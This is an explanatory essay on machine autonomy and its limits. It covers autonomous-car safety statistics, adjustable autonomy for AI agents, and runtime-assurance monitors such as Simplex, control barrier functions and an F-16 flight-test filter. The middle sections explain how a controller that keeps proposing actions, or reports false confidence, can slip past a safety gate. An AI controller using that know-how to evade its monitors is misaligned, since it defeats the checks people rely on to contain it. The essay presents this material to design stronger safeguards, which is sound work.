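Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when the US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have needed to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would have taken a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would have taken 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public began using the cars.

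Kalra and Paddock were right about testing, but companies put the cars into service anyway and accumulated the miles that way. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If there had been no fatal crash in that distance, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

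The rule of three no longer applies once there has been a failure. Waymo's headline figures combine fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, and they imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. After one, two or three failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8. The upper bound on fatal crashes is therefore somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles, depending on how many of the three killed someone. Mileage alone doesn't yet settle whether these cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the national rate counts deaths rather than crashes and includes rural roads and motorways.)

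The evidence about serious injuries is far stronger, since three crashes against 58 is very unlikely to be luck. Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used crash reports that outsiders can check. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews the reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. This agrees with Waymo's claims, although Waymo also wrote the reports.

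A national total can hide how little evidence there is from a particular city. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injury in 8.6 million miles, which its table shows as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate there is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, Waymo also had no such crashes, but over almost eight times as many miles, so the upper bound is 0.045, below the human rate of 0.15. Anyone deciding what the cars may do in Atlanta has to assume that experience in other cities applies there.

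### What an update does to the record

The 271 million miles also come from more than one version of the software. The strictest approach would reset *n* to 0 for each new version, so a frequently updated machine could never earn much authority. At the other extreme, the manufacturer could combine the records of all versions, but then years of good driving by older code could mask a serious new fault.

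A middle course is to ask how much the new version changes. Let *r* be the upper bound on the old failure rate, *q* the share of miles in which the new version acts differently, and *h* its failure rate in those miles. The new rate is then at most

*r* + *qh*.

Suppose the new version acts differently in one mile in a thousand, and the manufacturer will accept at most one additional fatal crash per 100 million miles. Then *h* must be below 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean miles in the changed situations to show. Collecting those miles in ordinary driving would take 300 million miles, as many as the manufacturer would need without knowing *q*. If it can stage the situations on a test track or in a faithful simulation, it needs only the 300,000. The calculation depends on finding all the differences, which is hard because one different decision can take the car into situations that the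 old version never met.

California does not require approval for an ordinary software update that leaves the permitted vehicles, roads, speeds and conditions unchanged. The California DMV requires manufacturers to offer updates when safety or a change in the law calls for them, and it forbids customers' cars to drive themselves until they have the latest validated version. Exempting ordinary updates from approval makes sense, because demanding another 25,000 miles for every repair would keep known faults on the road for longer. But it leaves the manufacturer to judge whether evidence gathered before the update still applies.

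Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues for recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, so that a change that breaks an assumption also withdraws the evidence. In one example, earlier trials of an automated insulin delivery system assumed that the pump read its glucose sensor every five minutes, so an update that changed the interval would flag those trials for review. Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", roughly the time that people keep relying on evidence after a change has undermined it. The argument is conceptual, and its usefulness depends on someone having recorded the assumption that later fails.

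### Adjusting authority during the work

Permits change over months, whereas under adjustable autonomy a machine's authority changes while it works. The change can follow an order from the operator, a request from the machine or a rule that people set beforehand. The drone might approach cool pipes by itself but hand the decision to the operator whenever it detects a hot one.

When a machine hands a decision to its operator, the operator may not answer. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), using software assistants that rescheduled meetings for their research group. An early version postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. To fix this, they had the assistant plan a sequence of steps in which it would ask the user, wait, perhaps postpone the meeting to give the user more time to reply,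 and eventually decide alone.

How long to wait is a matter of weighing an answer against the delay. Suppose the operator's decision would be worth *B* more than the machine's own, the operator answers at an average rate of *ρ* per minute, and waiting costs *w*(*t*) per minute, which rises with time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

*ρB* > *w*(*t*).

If the operator takes two minutes to answer on average, *ρ* is 0.5. Let *B* be 10, and let the penalty for waiting start at 1 per minute and rise by 1 each minute as the battery drains. The drone should then wait four minutes, and there is an 86% chance that the operator will answer in that time. The drone can also reduce the penalty for waiting, for instance by landing on a nearby roof. Whether it may approach the pipe after four minutes depends on the grant, not on the formula.

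Some proposals from 2026 tie authority to current evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a scheme in which a person sets a ceiling on what a software agent may do, and the agent's authority below that ceiling depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable to present conditions. Suppose tests showed that the drone's camera detects cables in daylight. At dusk the test report is still valid but no longer applies, so the drone loses permission to fly near cables, even though nobody has changed the drone or the policy. Permission returns in the morning, or once the camera passes tests in the dark, but it never exceeds the ceiling.

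Shajari also deals with permissions that become outdated before the machine uses them. Each change in authority advances a counter, and each approved action carries the counter's value from the time of approval. If an agent gets approval for a trade when the counter is at 41, and the counter reaches 42 while the order waits in a queue, a checkpoint rejects the order.

Shajari tested this on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker, using a regression suite, which is a set of scenarios that programmers rerun to check that software still behaves as intended. Authority contracted and recovered as designed, and the checkpoint rejected stale orders. These results are reasonable evidence that the mechanism can be built, which is all Shajari claims, but not that it prevents harm. Applying the idea to physical machines would take further work, because discarding a queued order does not cancel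 the momentum of a drone already halfway through a turn.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) uses a number, *α*, to set how much authority an AI agent gives a sub-agent when it passes on a subtask. At *α* = 0 the sub-agent only recommends, and at *α* = 1 it acts without review. A neural network learns how heavily to weigh safety against efficiency in each situation, so *α* should fall as risk rises. Sun proves that putting more weight on safety never makes the policy less safe, but not that the network will increase that weight at the right moment, which is the difficult part.

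The paper has no experimental results yet, and the planned experiments concern medicine, finance and education. Sun also makes a slip in a supporting result, stating that the shares of responsibility along a chain of agents add up to 1. Under the formula given, they add up to the first agent's *α*, because the formula leaves out any share the principal keeps.

For physical machines, intermediate values of *α* are a worse problem. Sun's system would blend the sub-agent's action with a baseline action. If the drone proposes to pass three metres to the left of a pole and the baseline route passes three metres to the right, the average goes into the pole. The safety requirement is also loose, since Sun's example allows up to 5% of decisions to be unsafe. For a drone that makes 480 decisions in a shift, that would permit 24 unsafe ones.

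### Authority for rare conditions

People grant a machine authority mostly because of how it performs in ordinary conditions, but it may need that authority most in rare ones. Understanding AI describes a case from October 2025, when Waymo had begun testing on freeways but had not cleared all its cars to use them. A routing error sent an uncleared car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in the rain. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. Driving on to the next exit might well have been safer, but the car was not authorized to do so.

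Rules that reduce a machine's authority as risk rises can make this worse, because in an emergency they shift decisions from the machine to a person who may have only seconds to understand the situation.

One answer is to grant authority for the emergency separately. A car not generally permitted to use freeways could still be allowed to drive at moderate speed to the next exit if it ends up on one. Engineers can gather evidence for so small a task on a closed road or with safety drivers, without waiting for the mistake to happen in service. The HAVEit car's power to brake in an emergency was a grant of this kind. Shajari's scheme also allows this, because it treats authority as having many dimensions. The drone could still be permitted to back away from a leak after losing permission to approach it.

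Engineers can also simulate rare conditions thousands of times, which is far quicker than waiting for a known danger to occur. But both methods work only for conditions that somebody has thought of, and a simulation may not reproduce how rain affects a real sensor.

When something happens that nobody foresaw, the machine has no relevant record and the person may have no relevant experience. In such cases, it is most sensible to let the machine take actions that are easy to undo. For the drone, that usually means backing off and hovering. For a car, it often means stopping, since a stopped car can drive on later, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind before it can move again.

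## How are the limits enforced when the controller cannot be trusted to keep them?

Backing off and hovering protects the drone only if something triggers it in time. The route-planning software is a poor choice for that job because it may be the part that has failed. It may include a neural network that nobody can check in every combination of light, wind and obstacles, or a recent update may have changed it. Engineers often leave such software unproven and place a much simpler, checked program between it and the motors. This program monitors the software's commands and intervenes before one of them breaks a limit, an approach called runtime assurance.

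### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s by the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues to make upgrades of control software safer. Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small checked program lets it rearrange the items but never add, delete or alter any, and then confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses a deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct.

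A motor command is harder to check than a list because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. The following cycle repeats many times a second.

1. The unproven controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the machine to predict its state after one short interval under that command.
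3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits from the predicted state, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

Let *S* be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep every limit. The switching rule, as *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) formulates it, is

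command = proposal, if the predicted next state is in *S*
command = backup, otherwise.

A proposal can pass this check and still be foolish. For example, the monitor would allow the drone to photograph the same pipe forty times.

Sha's main example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older laws could handle. The unproven controller can also be a person. After surgery, a patient may press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe however often the patient presses it. In automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets, the pilot is the unproven controller.

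Sha lists three conditions for this to work. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the monitor or the backup controller, both must run on time, and the backup controller must work despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur. A drone whose monitor shares a processor with its route planner could fail the second condition if the planner used up the processor's time. Sha's group therefore worked on putting the simple controller on a separate chip, where operating-system faults could not affect it.

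### Acting before the limit

The monitor can't wait until the machine reaches the limit. Consider a faster drone than the one at the chemical plant, flying straight at a fence. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a time *τ* to react and then brakes at rate *b*, it needs a distance of

*D* = *vτ* + *v*²/2*b*.

A drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 17.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. It travels 5 metres during the delay and 12.5 while braking. At 20 metres per second, it needs 60 metres to stop.

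Whether the monitor can accept a command also depends on the position and speed the drone would have at the next check. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, a command to hold 10 metres per second moves the drone 1 metre before the next check, so the monitor can accept it only if the drone is at least 18.5 metres from the fence. A command to accelerate at 4 metres per second squared would leave the drone closer to the fence and moving faster, so it requires about 19.7 metres.

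Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the states that satisfy a limit now from the states in which the machine can go on satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could save it. The set *S* has to exclude such states. Its defining property is forward invariance, which means that a machine that starts in the set stays in it. If *x*(*t*) is the machine's state at time *t*, then under a given controller

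*x*(0) ∈ *S* implies *x*(*t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0.

For the drone, *S* contains every combination of distance and speed in which the distance to the fence is at least *D*, and a controller that brakes makes *S* forward invariant. Stronger brakes shrink *D* and enlarge *S*, so a better backup controller allows the unproven one to fly faster or closer to the fence.

The drone's *S* has a formula because it involves only two numbers. An aircraft's state involves many more, so it may be impossible to write the set down in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check whether the aircraft stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe.

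### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a quantity *h*, calculated from the machine's state, that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The machine may use only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly as it runs out. Under this condition *h* can never fall below *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), which is always positive if *h* starts out positive. For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, the machine must have at least one available command that meets the condition in every state in the safe set.

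For the drone, leave out the reaction delay and let *h* be the distance to the fence minus the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*. Working out d*h*/d*t* gives an upper limit on the drone's acceleration *u*:

*u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

At 10 metres per second, with *b* = 4 and *γ* = 0.5 per second, the limit changes as follows.

| Margin left, *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 4 m/s² |
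| 20 m | 0: the drone may hold its speed |
| 10 m | −2 m/s²: it must brake at half strength |
| 0 m | −4 m/s²: it must brake as hard as it can |

When a machine has several controls, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

Choosing *h* is the difficult part. If the engineer had used the distance to the fence as *h*, the condition would allow a speed of 10 metres per second at 20 metres and then require braking at 5 metres per second squared. The drone can brake at only 4, so the distance alone is not a control barrier function for this drone and this *γ*.

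### Blending commands in an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a filter called Guardrails that avoids both the abrupt switch and the optimisation. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

command = (1 − *λ*) · pilot + *λ* · backup, where *λ* = exp(−*β* · max(0, *h*)).

Here *h* is the margin that would remain if the backup controller took over now. Guardrails simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and takes the smallest margin it finds. This calculation includes a check that the manoeuvre ends in a state the backup controller can hold. The constant *β* sets how late the filter steps in. If a drone used *β* = 0.1 per metre, the backup controller would have 1% of the control with 46 metres of margin, 10% with 23 metres, half with 7 metres and all of it with no margin.

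Blending avoids the crash in the earlier example, where a drone averaged two routes round a pole and flew into it, because *λ* rises as the margin falls. If the controller steers left and the backup controller steers right, the average may at first send the drone towards the pole. The margin then shrinks, and *λ* reaches 1 while the backup controller can still turn the drone aside. Singletary and colleagues' proof depends on the backup controller having full control at the edge of the safe set.

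Guardrails was tested with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 for trying out experimental flight software. Over five flights, a pilot on board flew 14 test points and deliberately tried to break limits on g-force and altitude, a geofence (a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross), and combinations of these. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from the fence without changing its altitude.

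In the altitude test, the jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against each in turn. *λ* never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In the geofence test, the pilot commanded a hard roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds while Guardrails, with *λ* close to 1, held the jet parallel to it. In a test of all three limits together, the jet banked at 75 degrees beside the fence. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just under the pilot's limit of 4 g. With a g-limit of 3 and nothing else changed, the jet would have had to make a wider turn and start it earlier.

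The aircraft exceeded only the g-limit, by what Singletary and colleagues call "fractions of a g". Guardrails enforced this limit only by limiting the commanded g to between 0.2 and 4. That would have been enough if the aircraft had followed commands with the smooth lag the model assumed, but the real actuators were more complicated and overshot. A small safety margin on the commanded range or a better actuator model could fix this.

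Singletary and colleagues describe other weaknesses. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down because *λ* fluctuated, shifting control back and forth. A stronger response near the limit would have reduced the bobbing, but they chose to leave the pilot more control. The guardrails also activated rather far above the floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits addressed. The model treated the jet as a point mass and left out wind.

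The flights are good evidence that the method works on a real, fast aircraft with real delays. They say much less about how often it would fail. Fourteen clean trials would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, by the calculation behind the rule of three, and the 14 count as clean only if one forgives the overshoots in g. A human also flew every test. Guardrails handles a command in the same way whatever its source, but software might press against a limit more persistently than a pilot would. (Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology of this kind.)

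### When the controller can keep trying

The pilot sent Guardrails a single stream of commands, but planning software often generates many candidate actions and submits another whenever the gate (the monitor and switch together) rejects one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that these repeated attempts can defeat a gate that works well on individual proposals.

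Suppose the gate applies a noisy statistical test that admits a bad action 5% of the time. If every proposal is bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*.

That is 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, because persistence is enough.

The chance that at least one bad route passes depends on whether the tests fail together. If the drone proposes ten routes past ten different pipes and the gate measures each clearance separately, the errors may be close to independent. If one wrong altitude reading spoils all ten tests, either every bad route passes or none does, and the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, each test fails in different circumstances, so the chances add up to 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty.

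A gate that checks each proposed action also becomes less reliable as more of the proposals are bad. Suppose it admits every good action and 5% of bad ones, and the controller keeps proposing actions until one passes. The action that passes will be bad about 5% of the time if half the proposals are bad, and about 83% of the time if 99% are. The gate is therefore weakest with a badly faulty controller, which is the case people install it for.

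Wan and colleagues fix this by certifying a whole set of actions before looking at any proposal. They limit the chance that the set contains even one bad action. If that chance is at most 5%, the controller has at most a 5% chance of getting a bad action through at that decision, however many proposals it makes and even if it can read the set and choose the worst member. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough, because if the set contains a bad action more than 5% of the time, some controller could choose a bad action every time there is one. A barrier function already meets the requirement when the model is correct and the machine's state is known, because its inequality defines the permitted commands in advance.

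A simpler remedy is to cap the number of proposals, as a cumulative budget does for other actions, and make each test stricter. With at most fifty proposals and a 0.1% chance of wrongly admitting each one, the chance of any wrong admission can't exceed 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

The guarantee also requires that the unproven controller have no way to command the motors except through the check. The machine carries out a proposed action only if it belongs to the certified set, and otherwise switches to the backup controller. The gate also must not loosen the check because of anything the controller reports. It may safely narrow the set to actions that the controller suggests, but if it skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a faulty controller that always reports high confidence will never be checked.

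Even with a certified set, the risks of successive decisions add up. If each of the drone's 480 decisions in a shift carries a 0.1% risk, the risk for the whole shift could be as high as 48%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a single statistical guarantee that the machine's true state lies within a calculated region throughout the period. A fixed rule then permits only actions that are safe from every state in that region, and adds no further chance of error.

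The region must be calculated carefully. Singletary and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone's state with 13 numbers. If each number has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only about 51% of the time.

Wan and colleagues present an early draft with proofs but no experiments. The arithmetic of repeated tries is sound. They say the vulnerable kind of gate is widely used but don't survey deployed systems, so it's unclear how many real machines have this weakness.

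### When the sensors cannot tell safe from unsafe

No gate can make up for information that its sensors don't provide. Suppose the drone wants to fly over the covered walkway, which is safe only if nobody is there. Let *a* be the chance that the gate approves the flight when somebody is underneath, *r* the chance that it refuses when the walkway is empty, and *δ* a measure of how well the sensor readings distinguish the two cases. *δ* is 0 if the readings look the same either way and 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues show that

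*a* + *r* + *δ* ≥ 1.

The gate's decision depends only on the readings, so its chance of approving can differ by at most *δ* between an empty walkway and an occupied one. It approves with probability 1 − *r* when the walkway is empty, so it must approve with probability at least 1 − *r* − *δ* when somebody is there.

If the roof hides everything, *δ* is 0, and a gate that approves 1% of dangerous flights must refuse at least 99% of harmless ones. If a microphone picks up footsteps and raises *δ* to 0.6, the gate must still refuse at least 39% of harmless flights. Better processing of the same readings can't lower these minimums.

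Engineers can get around the bound by removing the need to tell the two cases apart. They can lock the walkway gate during flights, which rules out one case beforehand, or choose a route that avoids the walkway, which is safe in both.

### Does the controller stop mattering?

Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because safety appears to depend on the gate alone. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the gate again when they change the controller. This would greatly benefit manufacturers who update their software every few weeks, since they could keep the same safety argument while replacing the software behind the gate.

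But the guarantee covers the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real machine differs significantly from the model. Suppose ice on the propellers reduces the fast drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, it now needs 21.7 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 17.5 metres will let it cross the fence by about 4 metres, even though every program works as designed. The usual remedy is to assume the worst braking considered plausible. This stops the drone from crossing the fence, but it also keeps the drone out of a strip 4 metres wide on days without ice, and it fails if conditions are worse than assumed.

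If the gate can fail, how often it does so depends on how often the controller needs it. Suppose the gate fails once in every thousand times it is needed. With a cautious controller that needs it once a month, it would fail about once every 83 years. With a reckless one that needs it a hundred times a day, it would fail about once every ten days. An update could turn the first kind of controller into the second without changing the gate.

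Wan and colleagues' theorem sets a ceiling on risk that holds for every possible controller, but the actual risk below that ceiling still depends on how often the gate has to intervene. If the ceiling is low enough, as it may be for a simple limit such as a drone's maximum altitude, people can reasonably do without evidence about the controller. For harder limits, they need evidence about both the controller and the gate. Hobbs and colleagues similarly describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, but not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller. Counting the gate's interventions before and after an update would be a simple way to notice that a new controller triggers it more often.

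### Faulty inputs

A gate that can move the machine can itself do harm if its inputs are false. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false readings. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

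The false readings that mattered were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers compared the values from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out a single spike, but the computers could accept a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first. A post in the pilots' forum thread *AF447*, apparently quoting an interim report from the investigation, attributes the command to two functions that protect against too high an angle of attack and against pitching up. If that is right, software meant to keep the aircraft within its limits caused the accident.

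Peer review, safety analysis, testing and simulation had all missed the flaw in the algorithm. Investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could not affect it.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives the sensor redundancy a monitor needs when an attacker controls some of its measurement channels. If up to *q* channels may be false, the channels left after removing any 2*q* must still determine the quantity that matters for safety. The number doubles because the monitor has to rule out the possibility that a different group of *q* channels is the false one. For example, if one altimeter may be false, the monitor needs three so that the two good ones can outvote it. A disagreement between only two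 would show that one is wrong but not which.

This condition assumes noise-free measurements and a monitor that intervenes only when the machine has actually left its normal range. A monitor with too few good sensors can still keep the machine safe by considering every state consistent with its readings and switching to the backup controller if any of them is dangerous. If one altimeter reads 30 metres and the other 6, the drone acts as though it were at 6. But a broken sensor can then interrupt the work, and an attacker may be able to do so at will. Al-Eryani derives these results for a model of a mobile-phone network. The logic of outvoting also applies to aircraft, but the numbers don't.

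The Qantas aircraft had enough sensors by this standard, because two of its three units were working normally. This redundancy made a correct answer possible but did not guarantee that the algorithm would produce it. Voting also relies on sensors failing independently, but three identical cameras facing a low sun may all miss the same cable.

Enforcement is harder when the gate itself depends on machine learning. To keep the drone away from people, the gate must find them in camera images, usually with a neural network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting a Simplex layer around systems that use foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data). The safety rules would apply to an explicit description of the scene, with objects and positions that a program can check.

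Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into this description. If the network misses a person, the monitor can't detect that the drone has broken the rule "stay 5 metres from people". They want the perception software to report "unknown" in conditions where it is unreliable, so that the monitor can react. That helps with fog or a dirty lens, but not when the network is wrong and has high confidence. Their paper is a research agenda, not a test of a working system. Where possible, it is safer to base a limit on something simpler, such as a laser scanner that stops the drone for any object.

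### Limits on a whole mission

The limits discussed so far concern things that could go wrong within seconds, but a machine can also fail its task through a series of individually harmless movements. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this with a simulated car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal on limited fuel. They planted faults in the high-level commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint or waste so much fuel that it could not finish.

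Several monitors were tested over 108 runs each. With no monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and similar dangers also achieved 44% and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead and also checked the mission's rules raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that violated a restricted zone from 31% to 15%. In a smaller trial with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

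The mission-level monitor achieved 72% when it predicted four steps ahead, but only 52% when it predicted one. In runs without planted faults, it also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how many steps it predicted.

The Simplex monitor's zero is only weak evidence against it, because a gate enforces only the limits it is given, and this monitor had no information about the mission. A restricted zone is a geofence, and the VISTA flights showed that a filter can enforce one on a fighter jet. The fuel budget differs because whether the car can still finish depends on every remaining leg of the journey.

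Limits of that kind make it harder to follow the basic idea of Simplex, that the monitor should be much simpler than the controller. To decide whether the inspection drone can still photograph its remaining points before the battery reaches 30%, a monitor might have to solve the same route-planning problem as the controller. Sha's sorting example suggests a way round this. The controller could submit a complete route with each command. The monitor would then only have to add up the energy and confirm that the route visits every point, which is easy even when finding such a route is hard. If the controller can't produce a route that passes, the monitor rejects the command.

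A good monitor is also of limited use if the backup controller is weak. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs with their mission-level monitor. In all of them, the backup controller took over but could not rescue the mission, because it could do little more than slow down and keep to its lane. Basic driving safety failed in 24 of the runs. Most took place in dense traffic.

A gate cannot directly enforce some limits because nobody can express them as a quantity. For example, the shift manager may want the drone to avoid distracting a crew during a delicate repair. She could approximate this by closing the airspace within 50 metres of the crew, which a gate can enforce, but the drone might still distract them from 60 metres away, or stay out when they would welcome a picture of the far side of the pipe. Someone who knows the crew still has to judge whether 50 metres is the right rule that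 afternoon.

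## Who should have the last word when the operator and the machine disagree?

Suppose the shift manager closes the airspace within 50 metres of the repair crew, and the crew then radios the operator to ask for a picture of the far side of the pipe. The operator steers the drone towards them, and the gate blocks the command. The operator has information that the software lacks. On another afternoon, the operator may give the same command because glare on the screen hides the crew. The software receives the same signal from the control stick both times, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether the operator can override the gate.

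### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one that the operator cannot pass. A soft limit warns or resists but lets the operator pass if they insist. For example, the drone might ignore any command to cross the fence, a hard limit, but enter the crew's airspace, a soft limit, if the operator holds down a second button.

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, answered this question differently. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so they can restrict the effect of a pilot's command. Flight-envelope protection uses these computers to keep the aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can fly safely. Since the A320 of the 1980s, Airbus has made most of these limits hard. If the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further. If the pilot holds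 it fully back, the aircraft climbs without exceeding 2.5 g or stalling. Boeing made the limits on its 777 soft. The control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, and the control column gets heavier as the aircraft slows towards a stall, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed both limits.

Airbus argues that a frightened pilot can't find the edge of the flight envelope by feel. If the aircraft enforces a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce. Without that limit, the same pilot might pull too gently and hit the mountain, or too hard and stall.

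Boeing argues that pilots should have the last word because the designers may not have foreseen the emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific, fell about 30,000 feet and pulled around 5 g in recovering, twice the aircraft's design limit. The 747 landed with a badly damaged tail, and everyone on board survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made the recovery longer, perhaps too long. But Airbus's protections might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over in the first place, so the example doesn't settle the argument.

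The two designs are more alike in practice than they sound. Airbus's computers drop most of the hard limits when they detect unreliable sensor data, and pilots can cause this themselves by switching off certain units. The limits are therefore soft for a crew with the knowledge and time to do that. The Qantas crew did not have that knowledge and time when false angle-of-attack readings made their A330 pitch down. The VISTA fighter's filter falls between the two designs because it left the pilot some control near the altitude limits and almost none at the geofence.

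### How sure does the machine have to be?

Consider a machine that can override its operator when it detects a hazard. Let *p* be the chance that the hazard is real, *B* the benefit of a correct override and *C* the harm of a wrong one, both measured against leaving the operator in charge. An override gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worthwhile if

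*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The value of *p* can be far lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a real hazard arises in one of every 100,000 hours, the detector catches 99% of them, and it gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours. A million hours will then contain 10 real hazards, of which the detector catches 9.9, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

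*p* = 9.9/(9.9 + 100) ≈ 0.09.

At 9%, the machine should override only if *B* is more than about ten times *C*. If *B* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the machine should override. If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, so it should not. In that case, engineers would have to cut false alarms tenfold, to about one in 100,000 hours, before the override did more good than harm.

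The operator's reaction is also evidence. Suppose operators resist 90% of wrong overrides, and 10% of correct ones because they haven't seen the danger. The same alarms then divide as follows.

| Alarms in a million hours | Real | False | Chance that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Operator resists | 1.0 | 90 | 1.1% |
| Operator does not resist | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |

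Even when *B* is 100 times *C*, an override that the operator resists barely passes the 1% threshold, while one that nobody resists passes it easily. This favours a machine that acts first and lets the operator cancel, but that design works only if the operator is awake, can see the hazard and has time to react. If operators resist correct and mistaken overrides equally often, their resistance doesn't help distinguish the two, and the chance that an override is correct stays at 9%.

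The benefit *B* also shrinks if the operator would have avoided the hazard anyway. If a pilot would escape 95% of hazards without help, an early override makes a difference in only one real case out of twenty. A *B* of 100*C* then falls to 5*C* and the threshold rises to 17%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real no longer justifies taking control. If the machine reacts faster than a person, it can avoid this problem by waiting. By the time only the machine could still escape, the pilot has had every chance to act, and a collision is easier to predict two seconds ahead than ten.

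### Waiting until the last instant

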